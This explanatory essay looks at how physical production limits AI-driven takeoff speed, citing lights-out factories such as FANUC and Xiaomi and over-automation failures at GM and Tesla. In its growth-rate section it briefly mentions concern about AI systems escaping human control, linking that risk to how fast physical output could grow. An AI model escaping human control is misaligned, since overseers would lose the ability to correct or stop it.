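# Physical bottlenecks on AI-driven automation and the speed of takeoff

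## Takeoff speed and the step from thinking to making

Takeoff speed is how quickly the world moves from AI that roughly matches people to AI that transforms the economy and the balance of power. Some researchers expect the decisive part of that change to take about a year or less, while others expect it to take a decade or two. Much of the disagreement is about physical production. AI can write software or prove a theorem without moving anything, but producing steel, medicines, power stations and houses requires machines and buildings that people still run, supply and repair. Any estimate of takeoff speed therefore depends heavily on how fast better thinking could increase physical production.

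Most discussions of takeoff speed measure from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work a person could do remotely, at a competitive cost. Two feedback loops might follow. One is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1966 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a better one. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a test for whether this loop would sustain itself. Suppose the research effort on AI algorithms doubles while the stock of chips stays the same. If the algorithms at least double in quality, the same chips can run at least twice as many AI researchers and the loop continues;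 otherwise it fades. Estimates from past research are consistent with either outcome.

An industrial explosion is a loop in which automated factories build more automated factories, so that physical output compounds without more human workers. This loop cannot run today because factories cannot produce the workers they need. A firm that doubles its machines but keeps the same staff gets much less than double the output, since it has too few people to run the extra machines. Once robots can do the work, factories can produce their own labor. Twice as many robots in twice as many factories then make about twice as much of everything, including more robots and factories. Economists call this constant returns to scale, and the loop needs no new inventions to keep going.

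### Growth rates and doubling times

The usual way to compare such loops is by doubling time. At a continuous growth rate of g per year, a quantity doubles in 0.69/g years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). At a rate of 0.7 a year, it therefore doubles in about one year. That is annual growth of roughly 100% rather than 70%, because the additions made during the year also grow. Rich economies grow at about 2% a year, so they double in about 35 years.

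Growth of 2% a year raises output by a little over a fifth in ten years, while doubling every year raises it about a thousandfold. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that where output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. This is why people who worry about military power, or about AI systems escaping human control, care about the speed of physical growth as well as its eventual size.

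### Cognitive and physical automation in late 2026

AI's cognitive abilities rose steeply in the second half of 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct a day later (Lean community blog 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). By djbinder's count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI systems, or people leaning heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

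Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, since a computer can check the answer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on ordinary paid work, using 240 finished freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The agents received the original brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model launched in November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for that model and 17.9% to 21.3% for three other recent models.

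Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that need physical labour or dealings with other people, so the 41.3% figure is a share of self-contained computer projects and is weak evidence about whole jobs. Models also fell short in tests on office work. The research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round, which included Fable 5.2, met the employee standard. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the new model "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks on a computer and explicitly leaves out the physical world.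 AGI that can also do physical work had not arrived by the end of 2026, though the gap had narrowed a great deal in one year.

Very little of this has reached the factory floor. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 372 mathematics papers. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expects such work to prove useful in time. Factories ran 5 million industrial robots in 2025, up 9% from 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that pace the stock doubles in about eight years. Most of these robots' work is also far from general-purpose. Industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than people, but they could neither see nor reason, and engineers had to program every motion in advance. Robots that could switch between tasks as a person does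 are scarce. By May 2025 manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total, and in September 2026 Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* described a widening gap between practical factory machines and the humanoids in the headlines.

### Why the physical loop starts later and runs slower

The standard account of this lag is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the Oxford research institute Forethought. They offer it as a rough research note, and some of its numbers are guesses, but most of its reasoning does not depend on those numbers.

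They expect AI to automate cognitive work first, partly because people leave a vast record of it in documents, meeting notes and, potentially, screen recordings. There is no comparable record of how people use their hands to tighten a fitting or feed a press, and collecting one is expensive. One common method is to have people operate robots by remote control and record what they do. AI research, the work that would drive an intelligence explosion, is also a fairly narrow set of activities, while physical production includes everything from welding to wiring a building. Finally, cognitive tasks are wholly virtual, so an AI system doing them avoids the complications of working in the physical world.

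Binder disputes part of this. He argues that AGI would be able to control robots competently, because an AI that could do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, would already have the necessary spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. In Anthropic's own trials, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from its predecessor's 27.6%, which gives his view some early support. But the result is weak evidence about factories, because a simulation leaves out worn parts, slippery surfaces and much else that makes physical work hard. Even if Binder is right, the intelligence explosion could still begin before AI can control robots competently, because AI might become very good at coding and AI research well before it could do every remote job.

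Two arguments suggest that the industrial loop will also run more slowly, one about rates of improvement and one about copying. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that computation per dollar doubles about every two years, and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or faster. These gains multiply, so a fixed budget buys nearly three times as much AI work each year. For robots, they guess that efficiency doubles every one to four years. Even the fast end of that range is slower than the pace in AI, though the comparison is loose because they cite no measured trend for robots.

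The firmer argument is that AI systems can be copied much faster than robots. When a company finishes training an AI system, it can run millions of copies in parallel almost at once, on chips it already has. Even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, making millions would take years, because each needs motors, sensors and metal, and the factories that make them need building too. Building a complex factory from scratch also takes longer than training an AI system.

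An industrial feedback loop can start slowly and still be strong. Algorithmic research will probably run into diminishing returns, whereas factories that copy themselves can keep multiplying until they reach physical limits. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill argue in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for industry than for software. The industrial and software loops also depend on each other. More power stations and chip plants give AI more computation to run on. Without robots, extra AI eventually stops being worth its cost, because there is less and less that advice alone can improve.

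### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work, but AI systems plan it, monitor it through cameras and microphones, and advise each worker in real time. They place this stage first because it needs only cognitive advances. It ends when people are working about as productively as human bodies allow.

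The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories, where AI-directed machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. A network of factories would reproduce itself, with some plants making parts for the machines that other plants use. The phrase "self-replicating robot" can therefore mislead, because no single robot would build a copy of itself, and many of the machines would look nothing like people. Forethought expects a gradual transition to this stage, with people keeping the tasks they do best until robots surpass them at those too.

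The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble a wide range of structures. The argument for it is that small things can reproduce faster than large ones, as bacteria do. It is by far the most speculative stage, and a very fast takeoff in physical output would not strictly require it. In the later podcast, Davidson and MacAskill call the second and third stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing".

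### From a design to a product

If an AI system designs a better electrical transformer, making a million of them still requires a way to control the machines that wind the copper and stack the steel. It also requires factories, power, copper and steel, and enough robots if robots are to do the work. People may still have to do some tasks, such as approving the design for use on the grid or repairing a machine that has failed in an unfamiliar way. Output can grow no faster than the slowest of these requirements allows. Economists use the term "weak link" for a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits total output, however fast the other tasks improve.

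AI-directed human labour matters partly because it bypasses the first two parts of the chain. An AI system can tell a person what to do when no robot can do the job or none is available.

Physical bottlenecks can delay growth, slow it or cap output. Suppose an economy would double every year once automated. If a slow first round of construction delayed the start by two years, the economy would double eight times in the ten years after AGI, reaching 256 times its original size. If costly materials instead stretched the doubling time to two years, it would double five times, reaching 32 times its original size. A cap on output, such as a limit on available energy, may make no difference for years and then stop growth altogether. A list of bottlenecks is therefore of little use for estimating takeoff speed unless it is clear which of these effects each one has.

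### Yearly doubling or a modest rise

At the high end, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using existing production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. Forethought gets a similar initial figure and thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks. At the low end, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas has published a scenario, reproduced by 80,000 Hours, in which AI raises the growth of US output per person from 1.9% to 2.1% a year for a decade. Americans would then be about 2% richer at the end of the decade than they would otherwise have been. The same chart also has lines for explosive growth and human extinction, so the bank's economists had not dismissed the extreme cases.

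The two camps are partly answering different questions. Binder's figure applies to an economy in which machines can already do all the work of production, and he says nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. The modest forecasts cover the next ten years and mostly assume that AI remains a tool that makes human workers somewhat more productive. Both could be right, with the modest forecasts holding first and Binder's figure applying later. They also measure different things, since Binder counts physical output and declines to convert it into GDP because, he argues, prices would collapse for anything machines could make without limit.

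Whether full automation is achievable remains disputed. According to 80,000 Hours, most arguments against explosive growth are arguments that sufficiently autonomous robots will not exist. That seems broadly right, but it understates the sceptics' case. A handful of hard-to-automate manual tasks, or laws that keep people in certain roles, could prevent full autonomy for a long time, and financial markets show no sign that investors expect a jump in growth. People who expect AI to keep advancing disagree about pace. One group foresees an intelligence explosion lasting three to twelve months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. The other expects both to build up together over five to twenty years, driven mainly by chips and robots. Even Binder thinks that, if AGI arrived tomorrow, total production would take several years to double, because today's economy has so few autonomous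 robots.

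## What lights-out factories automate and where people remain

Factories that run for long periods with nobody on the floor have existed for decades. Engineers call them lights-out or dark factories because machines can work without lighting. They come closer than any other plants to production without labour, so they are a good place to see which jobs machines have taken over and which people still do.

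### How a plant runs unattended

A plastics plant in Vernon, Connecticut, was a very simple lights-out factory. Fourteen injection-moulding machines there made gears for lawn sprinklers and printers overnight and dropped them into boxes on a conveyor, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002). Workers came in each morning to collect the gears and prepare them for delivery.

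A night like that requires several conditions at once. The product does not change during the run, and raw material reaches each machine without anybody carrying it. Engineers have programmed every motion in advance, and the program works only if each part is in the expected position. Sensors stop a machine when something goes wrong. The plant also has to start the night with enough material, spare tools and empty boxes to last until people return.

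Supplying machines with material can be as hard as building them. *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) describes an unattended manufacturing system at FANUC, the Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls. Kusuda interviewed Tetsuro Mori, the engineer who conceived the system's way of moving material. He complains that earlier reports on FANUC discussed only the intelligent robots, not the material handling that made unattended operation possible.

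Space for waiting parts matters too. *Flexible Manufacturing Systems*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Whitney, 2004), compares two early American flexible manufacturing systems from the same builder. Each was a group of computer-controlled machine tools, linked by automatic transport, that could make several kinds of part. The Ingersoll-Rand system had six machines around a conveyor loop, each with room for one part waiting to go in and one waiting to leave. It "basically ran itself". The Caterpillar system had 12 machines in a line and two carriers that shared a single rail and held one part each. Its designers left out the waiting spaces to save about $75,000 per machine. A finished part then had to stay in its machine until a carrier was free, and a carrier that arrived with a new part had nowhere to put it down.

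The Japanese machine-tool maker Yamazaki Mazak built a lights-out factory in the mid-1980s. Whitney, who visited it in 1991, reports that tool breakage was the main failure that prevented unattended running. Mazak eliminated it by making shallower, slower cuts at night so that the machines could run unattended. Faults that no sensor catches can be expensive. Manbir Sodhi, an engineering professor, told the Wall Street Journal about a small machine shop where a die broke one night during a job in a costly alloy. The machine had no way to alert anyone, and the loss wiped out the shop's profit for the quarter.

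### What people still do

Unattended running mostly moves human work to another time of day. People set up the machines and load tools and material during the day, and the machines run on those supplies overnight. People also handle changeovers to new products, maintenance, and working out why something stopped.

Samuel Pierson, who ran the Connecticut gear company, first tried lights-out production in 1974 with two machines behind a partition, but they could not run for hours and still make parts precise enough to sell. When better machines arrived in 1993, he built a separate factory for them because he did not want people fiddling with them. He argued that staff tend to keep a faulty machine running, and that it is better to find it broken in the morning and look for the root cause. People left the floor at night, but someone skilled enough to diagnose the fault still had to come in the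 next day.

Sometimes that person can stay at home. Air Products, which runs many small plants making industrial gases, had no full-time operators at most of them by 2002. If a valve stuck, the plant sent a signal to an operator miles away, who first tried to restart the process by computer and drove to the site if that failed. One person could cover several plants this way. Making gas is an unusually easy case, though, because the product flows through pipes and never changes.

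In ordinary manufacturing the gains were smaller. Evans Findings, a metal-stamping firm in Rhode Island, ran its second shift with no people, but lights-out work accounted for only about 5% of its products, and the firm still had 49 workers. At the Japanese machine-tool maker Okuma, operators make the small batches by day and robots machine the medium-sized ones by night, according to Seisanzai Japan.

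Removing the last few people from a factory is also expensive. Steve Ward, a general manager at IBM, told the Wall Street Journal that in the 1980s he and his colleagues had pictured assembly with no people. They found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money", and that the money was better spent designing products that were easier to assemble.

### FANUC and Philips

FANUC's headquarters in Oshino, Japan, is the most famous lights-out site. Robots there are usually said to have been building other robots since about 2001 with no people present, running for up to 30 days at a time. RCR Wireless traces the 30-day figure to a 2003 CNN article, and it matches the 720 hours Kusuda gives for FANUC's unattended system. The figure is therefore credible as the longest unattended run for part of the site, but FANUC does not describe the whole complex that way.

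FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories* describes the work done in each building. Robots carry out every step in making servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive motors, from mounting circuit boards to testing. Finished robots travel automatically to a test area and run there without help. In the machining plants, robots tend the machine tools for long unmanned stretches, "including nights and weekends". Workers and collaborative robots together assemble the heavy parts of larger products, such as injection-moulding machines. BLDGBLOG (2010) reproduced a press description in which a visitor might see four people on a factory floor as big as a football field, which seems about right for the site as a whole.

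FANUC's sheet-metal plant, which makes cabinets for robot controllers, opened in 2000 as the company's first attempt at full automation. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, the first building suffered from awkward parts handling and frequent short stoppages. The second, from 2011, was much more reliable because it had a new layout, buffers between processes and robots with built-in cameras. FANUC began renewing the original building in 2022, after two decades of automating this one fairly simple product with its own robots and engineers. The stated goal was still to run for long hours "with minimal staff", rather than with none.

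The nine quality inspectors said to be the only people at Philips' shaver plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, cannot be its whole staff. Evertiq's *Philips shed 100 workers in Holland* cites a Reuters report that the plant had 1,500 employees around 2010, when Philips planned to cut more than 100 jobs there. Many of them may have worked away from the robots, since Drachten also houses Philips' shaver research and development. Nine is probably the number of inspectors on the robot line. The number of robots usually given in the same story, 128, is plausible. A supplier's case study in Industrial Automation India, *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors*, gives more than 120 robots and 40 flexible parts feeders, and a version in AutomatykaOnline, *Future-proof assembly concept for high-end shavers*, gives 200 robots.

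The line also depended on people further away from it. Assembly Magazine reported that a German firm, BWM, designed and built it. A Philips spokesperson quoted in Expatica's *Philips heads back home* said the company needed highly qualified people to operate the robots. The line made only the expensive models. Standard shavers still relied mostly on manual labour, according to Instrumentation.co.za's *Future-proof assembly concept for high-end shavers* (2017).

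### China's dark factories

Most of the recent publicity has gone to China, above all to the phone plant that Xiaomi opened in Beijing's Changping district in 2024. *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) reports that the plant cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $343 million) and has 11 production lines that can make more than 10 million phones a year. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* said it had no human workers on site. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, made a narrower claim in a video that New Atlas covered in 2024, saying that 100% of the "key processes" were automated.

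The processes that Lei left out still employ many people. Schmidt toured the plant at Xiaomi's invitation and published *Factory visit at Xiaomi* in February 2026. He puts the degree of automation at 81%. A Xiaomi line has 220 employees and makes 600 phones an hour, while a conventional line needs about 450 employees to make 300, so Xiaomi uses about three-quarters less labour per phone. If all 11 lines have similar staffing, the plant employs more than 2,000 people. Xiaomi supplied these figures and did not let visitors take photographs inside.

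Duc describes some of the remaining workers loading components into the machines that populate circuit boards and moving finished phones to the packaging equipment. Schmidt saw people cleaning camera lenses under a microscope in a clean room. Others supervise and maintain the machines, work that robots cannot yet do, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. Some of these jobs need fine touch or judgement, but others exist only because nobody has automated the step between two automatic machines.

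Xiaomi says it assembles a phone in about six seconds, but that is the interval between phones leaving one line. SlashGear calculates that 10 million phones a year is one every 3.15 seconds for the whole plant, and calls the company's "one phone per second" an exaggeration. Eleven lines at 600 phones an hour would reach 10 million in about nine weeks of continuous running, so either most lines are slower than the one Schmidt saw, or they stand idle for much of the year. Limited demand for Xiaomi's phones could explain idle lines.

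All About Industries reports that a newer Xiaomi plant in Wuhan makes an air conditioner every 6.5 seconds with very few workers. Early coverage of the phone plant was similar, so it makes sense to wait for a head count. *Shining a Light on the Lack of Fully Automated "Dark Factories"*, from the American construction and engineering firm Gray, says that truly dark factories remain rare, though a few highly automated sites around the world come close.

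### Why automation favours long runs of similar products

Fixed production lines keep their machines busy, but a manufacturer may need years to earn back the cost and loses money if customers stop wanting the part. Job shops, where workers move each order between general-purpose machines, can make almost anything, but their machines sit idle most of the day. Whitney cites a claim that some do useful work only 5% of the time. Flexible manufacturing systems were meant to fall between the two, with enough automation to run at night while still making a wide enough range of parts to fill small orders.

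*Postindustrial Manufacturing*, a 1986 study by Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School, compared 35 such systems in the United States with 60 in Japan. The equipment was similar, but firms used it differently. The American systems made an average of 10 kinds of part each, and the Japanese systems made 93. Eighteen of the Japanese systems ran untended for part of the time, while none of the American ones did. Jaikumar attributed the difference to management. He argued that American firms used flexible machines to make large numbers of a few parts, while Japanese engineers worked on reliability until the machines could be left alone.

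Later data support only part of this. *FMS in Use* (Tchijov, 1989) compared 799 systems from 26 countries and found that the main user countries averaged almost the same number of product variants per system, between 172 and 182. Japan still led the United States on other measures, with smaller average batches (104 units against 128) and larger staff reductions (a factor of 6 against 4.7). American firms may have caught up on variety, since they installed more than 60% of their systems after 1982, or the two studies may have counted different kinds of installation. Whitney also credits the Japanese with making flexible systems reliable enough for lights-out work, but he is sceptical of Jaikumar's larger claim that American industry suffered by using them less flexibly. He calls flexible systems a niche technology that works when its users have modest aims.

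The history of the early systems supports him. Many tried to make too many kinds of part, and each part needed about ten tools at any one machine. Scheduling those tools became a serious problem that nobody had planned for. Mazak responded by splitting its factory into simple cells with identical machines and tool sets. Tchijov noticed Japanese producers going back to simpler systems of three or four machining centres. Gray says IBM's lights-out keyboard plant closed because its robots could not handle variations in the product line. General Motors and Tesla had related trouble in car assembly.

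Variety is expensive because, although the owner can move a robot arm to another job, much of the rest of the installation fits only one product. A common rule of thumb in the industry is that a working installation costs about three times as much as the arm alone. The rest goes on grippers, feeders, fixtures, safety equipment, programming and weeks of testing. For a $30,000 arm, that would be another $60,000, which adds 6 cents to each unit over a million units and $60 over a thousand. Inspection can cost even more than handling. In one IBM system for making hard discs that Tchijov describes, it took 90% of the total investment.

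Cheaper programming and better cameras have shifted this boundary. Drachten's feeders can be set up for a new part in a few minutes with no change of hardware, according to the robot supplier's European sales director, and the type of razor on the line can change every day. Xiaomi says it can switch a line to a new phone in ten hours instead of a week. But these changes are between very similar products, and people still do much of the design work that makes them possible. Much of that work is engineering on a computer. AI that could do it well would cut the fixed cost of each installation, making automation profitable on much shorter production runs.

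### Why FANUC did not grow explosively

FANUC is the nearest existing case of machines making machines, and a person quoted by BLDGBLOG described it as "basically just robots reproducing themselves". It makes an unusual share of its own inputs, including servo motors, amplifiers, controls, die castings, pressed and plastic parts, and cabinets. But its list of factories has no steelworks, aluminium smelter, chip plant or power station, and the precision gears that let a robot's joints move accurately come largely from specialists such as Nabtesco, another Japanese company. Robot output could compound through self-reproduction only if all of these suppliers grew at the same rate, and most of them are much less automated than FANUC.

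A count of workers on the floor leaves out other people the plant depends on. Industrial Automation India lists preventive maintenance, high-level programming and supervision as essential human work there. Progress comes from engineers who study a bottleneck and redesign the process around it. In the sheet-metal plant, the third building had 25% more capacity than the second, which was of similar size, and the renewed first building had 40% more than the third. Together these gains come to 75% between 2011 and 2022, or about 5% a year. This is one process in one company, but robots working on robot parts did not by themselves produce fast improvement there.

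Even so, demand was probably the tighter limit. FANUC has no reason to build robots that nobody has ordered, and each customer needs both an integrator such as BWM to install the arm and a job where it pays for itself. The modest growth of the world's stock of industrial robots reflects both how quickly customers find such jobs and how quickly factories can build arms. When FANUC wanted to expand in 2015, it pledged $1 billion, which had to come from sales to other firms.

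Demand would no longer limit robot production in an economy that wanted as many robots as it could get, and capable AI could take over much of the integrators' design work. Suppliers would then limit FANUC's output. The company could add assembly cells fairly quickly, but it would still have to wait for gears, chips and steel from plants that depend on many more people than its own.

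## Why heavily automated factories failed

Over-automation means automating more of a process than the machines can run reliably, so that output or quality falls. The two best-known cases are General Motors (GM) in the 1980s and Tesla in 2017 and 2018. Both companies tried to automate fitting thousands of parts from many suppliers into a car that comes in several versions, which is far more varied work than moulding gears overnight. An industrial explosion would need machines to do that kind of work almost everywhere, so it matters whether better AI could remove the causes of these failures.

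### General Motors and the Hamtramck plant

When Roger Smith became chairman of GM in 1981, Japanese carmakers were winning American customers with cheap, reliable small cars. Smith blamed GM's labour costs and decided to replace workers with machines. GM had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to *GM Centennial* (Weber 2008).

The showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in September 1985 to make Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles. It cost about $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*. The vehicles carried parts along cables buried in the floor. Even with this automation, GM planned for 4,500 workers and 60 cars an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985).

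Much of the equipment failed as soon as production began. In IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile*, the industry analyst Maryann Keller described paint robots spraying each other and lines stopped for hours while technicians debugged software. Computers also sent wrong instructions, so body parts ended up on the wrong cars. A Toyota adviser, Susumu Uchikawa, had warned GM that it was overloading the plant with untested automation and a new workforce. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* reproduces a passage saying that guided vehicles wandered off course, robots fitted Buick bumpers to Cadillacs, and GM had to send cars to an old Cadillac plant for repainting. The famous story of robots painting each other may be exaggerated. An engineer who worked with the plant in the late 1980s commented on the blog that some spray may have landed on other robots, but that people imagine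 a gunfight.

The monitoring system helped little, because its computers produced more data than workers had time to read. A year after opening, Hamtramck was running at half its capacity, according to the University of Texas's *Results*, which draws on a 1991 article in The Economist. In late 1986, two of GM's newest plants had substantially more workers and lower productivity than many older factories, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*. Smith conceded that "the software has been a problem". GM had also planned to build its next family cars at independent workstations served by robot carriers, but it fell behind schedule and returned to a conventional moving line.

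Automation could increase the number of workers needed because somebody had to look after the machines. Robert Lutz, a senior executive at several American carmakers, gives this explanation in the Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*. GM replaced workers on the line with technicians, who cost more, and with expensive equipment that paid off only if it ran all the time.

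Hamtramck did recover, and its productivity rose 65% between 1986 and 1991. Its manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that simply taking out the unproven and misapplied technology improved production, though he gave most of the credit to involving the workforce. GM had less success at its axle plant in Saginaw, Michigan, which was meant to run with 42 hourly workers on two shifts and nobody on the third. The plant could switch between axle designs in under ten minutes, but it never ran lights-out, and GM closed it in 1992.

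### NUMMI

GM closed its factory in Fremont, California, in 1982, after years of bad labour relations in which absenteeism often exceeded 20%. The site reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture that Toyota managed. According to Helper and Henderson (2016), 99% of the assembly workers had worked there under GM. Toyota replaced pages of narrow job categories with two, organised people into teams, and gave workers more power to stop the line when they saw a problem.

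Toyota made only incremental investments in new technology. *Interdependence of Technology and Work Systems* (Kochan, Helper and colleagues, 2020) reports that within two years NUMMI was the most productive car plant in the United States and had the highest quality. The University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* reports that NUMMI only matched GM's high-tech factories on productivity. Either result counts against GM's strategy, because NUMMI achieved it without the robots.

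NUMMI had other advantages, however. It built a car that Toyota designed, and most of the parts came from Japan. Helper and Henderson cite an estimate that parts from Japanese suppliers had about a tenth as many defects as parts from American ones. Good parts and an easily assembled car reduce the hours a plant needs, whoever manages it.

### Where the $90 billion comes from

Retellings of the GM story often put the cost of automation at $90 billion. Mark Graban of Lean Blog repeats the number, but the column he found when looking for a reference doesn't give a source. The figure probably comes from GM's total capital spending from 1980 to 1990, which is the closest match in its accounts. *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and Control Systems* (Jensen, 1993) puts that spending at $87.5 billion.

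If so, it covers everything GM spent on buildings, presses, tooling for new models and replacements for worn equipment. About $63 billion of it only offset depreciation. The smaller figure, $45 billion, has the same problem. Helper and Henderson describe it as spending on acquisitions and automation between 1980 and 1985, but Jensen's annual figures for all capital spending in those six years total $43 billion. GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, said in 1986 that the company had spent the $45 billion "on the automotive business".

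By late 1986 GM had built six new assembly plants and refurbished 12 other facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Close 11 Midwest Plants, Cut 29,000 Jobs*. If each new plant cost as much as Hamtramck, the six cost about $3 billion in total, including buildings. Robots and their controls were therefore probably a small part of the $90 billion. GM's capital programme was an expensive failure, but it is weak evidence about the return on automation alone.

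### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla bought the NUMMI plant in 2010 and made its own attempt at heavy automation there. For the Model 3, the company's first mass-market car, chief executive Elon Musk wanted an extremely automated factory, which he called an "alien dreadnought". Carmakers usually test a new line with cheap temporary tooling, but Reuters reported in April 2017 that Tesla had skipped this step and ordered the permanent equipment straight away. Engineers would therefore find many of their mistakes on the permanent line.

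Production began in July 2017 and fell far behind Musk's and Tesla's published targets.

| Period | Target | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2017 | More than 1,600 cars | 260 cars |
| End of December 2017 | 5,000 a week | 793 in the last seven working days |
| End of March 2018 | 2,500 a week (revised) | 2,020 in the last week |
| End of June 2018 | 5,000 a week (revised) | 5,031 in the last week |

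The first bottleneck was in Nevada, where an automated line assembled battery cells into modules. Musk told investors that Tesla had to redesign two of the line's four zones, and rewrite their software, after a supplier failed to deliver a working system. Tesla brought in semi-automated lines to keep producing modules while it waited for its German engineering subsidiary to build a new automated line and ship it to Nevada.

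Tesla removed a network of conveyor belts that carried parts to the assembly line at Fremont. Musk told CBS News in April 2018 that the network was crazy and complex, and agreed that robots had slowed production. He also told investors about a machine he called "Flufferbot", which placed fibreglass mats on the battery pack. Robots were bad at picking up soft material, and the machine kept stopping the line. Tesla then tested whether the mats made the car quieter, and removed them after finding that they did not. On 13 April Musk wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake", that the mistake was his, and that humans were underrated.

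Output recovered mainly because Tesla put people back, though it kept the robots that welded the car bodies. The company moved to round-the-clock shifts and hired hundreds of workers a week. In June it added an assembly line under a large tent, with far less automation than the main line, which produced about a fifth of the cars made in the record week at the end of that month. Tesla did not hold that pace at first. It averaged about 4,100 Model 3s a week in the next quarter (53,239 in total) and about 4,700 a week in the last quarter of 2018 (61,394 in total).

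### Boeing, Adidas and the cost of idle machines

Boeing had similar trouble with the robots it began using in 2015 to assemble fuselage sections of its 777 airliner, a job that involves about 60,000 fasteners. The robots worked in pairs. One drilled a hole from outside the metal skin and inserted the fastener, while the other held the far end from inside. The two were very hard to keep synchronised, and mechanics had to finish work the robots had left undone, often out of sequence and on overtime. Boeing abandoned the system in 2019 and replaced it with drilling machines that move along tracks on the fuselage, while mechanics insert the fasteners by hand.

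Adidas's two highly automated "Speedfactories" worked, but their range was too narrow to justify keeping separate plants for them. The company opened them in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta to make running shoes close to its customers instead of in Asia. Each could make around 500,000 pairs a year, while Adidas sold about 400 million. The machines suited shoes with knitted uppers and could not make leather models such as the Stan Smith. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both factories by April 2020 and move some of the technology to suppliers in China and Vietnam, which it said would use existing capacity better and let it apply the methods to more products.

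Computer makers had already learned that idle machines can be expensive. Steve Jobs built a highly automated factory for his company NeXT, but its computers sold so badly that the equipment ran at a tiny fraction of its capacity, according to a column in Assembly Magazine.

### How small faults stop a long line

Simple arithmetic explains many of these failures. Suppose a line has 100 stations, and a stop at any one halts the whole line. If each station works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the line runs about 90% of the time (0.999^100). If each works 99% of the time, the line runs about 37% of the time, and at 98%, about 13%.

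Real lines do a little better, because a machine seldom breaks while it is standing still. If stations fail only when the line is running, their stops never overlap, and the line runs about 91% of the time when each station works 99.9% of the time, and 50% when each works 99% of the time. Even so, a long line of individually reliable machines can be stopped much of the time. Buick City, a GM complex in Flint, Michigan, with 250 robots, averaged 10 cars an hour in its first three months, about 13% of its capacity of 74, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Buick Sets Pace for General Motors*. Slow running and defective cars probably explain part of the shortfall, but stations that worked 98% of the time would have been enough to produce it.

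Buffers, which are stocks of part-finished work between stations, reduce the output lost to stops. If the line whose stations each run 99% of the time is divided into ten groups of ten, each group runs about 90% of the time. As long as the buffers between groups never run empty or fill up, a stop in one group does not affect the others, and the line's output rises from 37% of its maximum to about 90%. But buffers take up a lot of space. On a line making 60 cars an hour, covering a half-hour stop takes 30 unfinished cars at each of the nine gaps between groups, or 270 in all.

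Workers can have the same effect without the extra space. Suppose a worker at each station can fix nine out of ten faults before the line has to halt, for instance by reseating a part or finishing a weld by hand. Each station then halts the line 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, and output again rises from 37% to 90%. A company that removes those workers needs machines ten times as reliable to keep the same output. This is probably the main reason removing the last few people from a plant costs so much.

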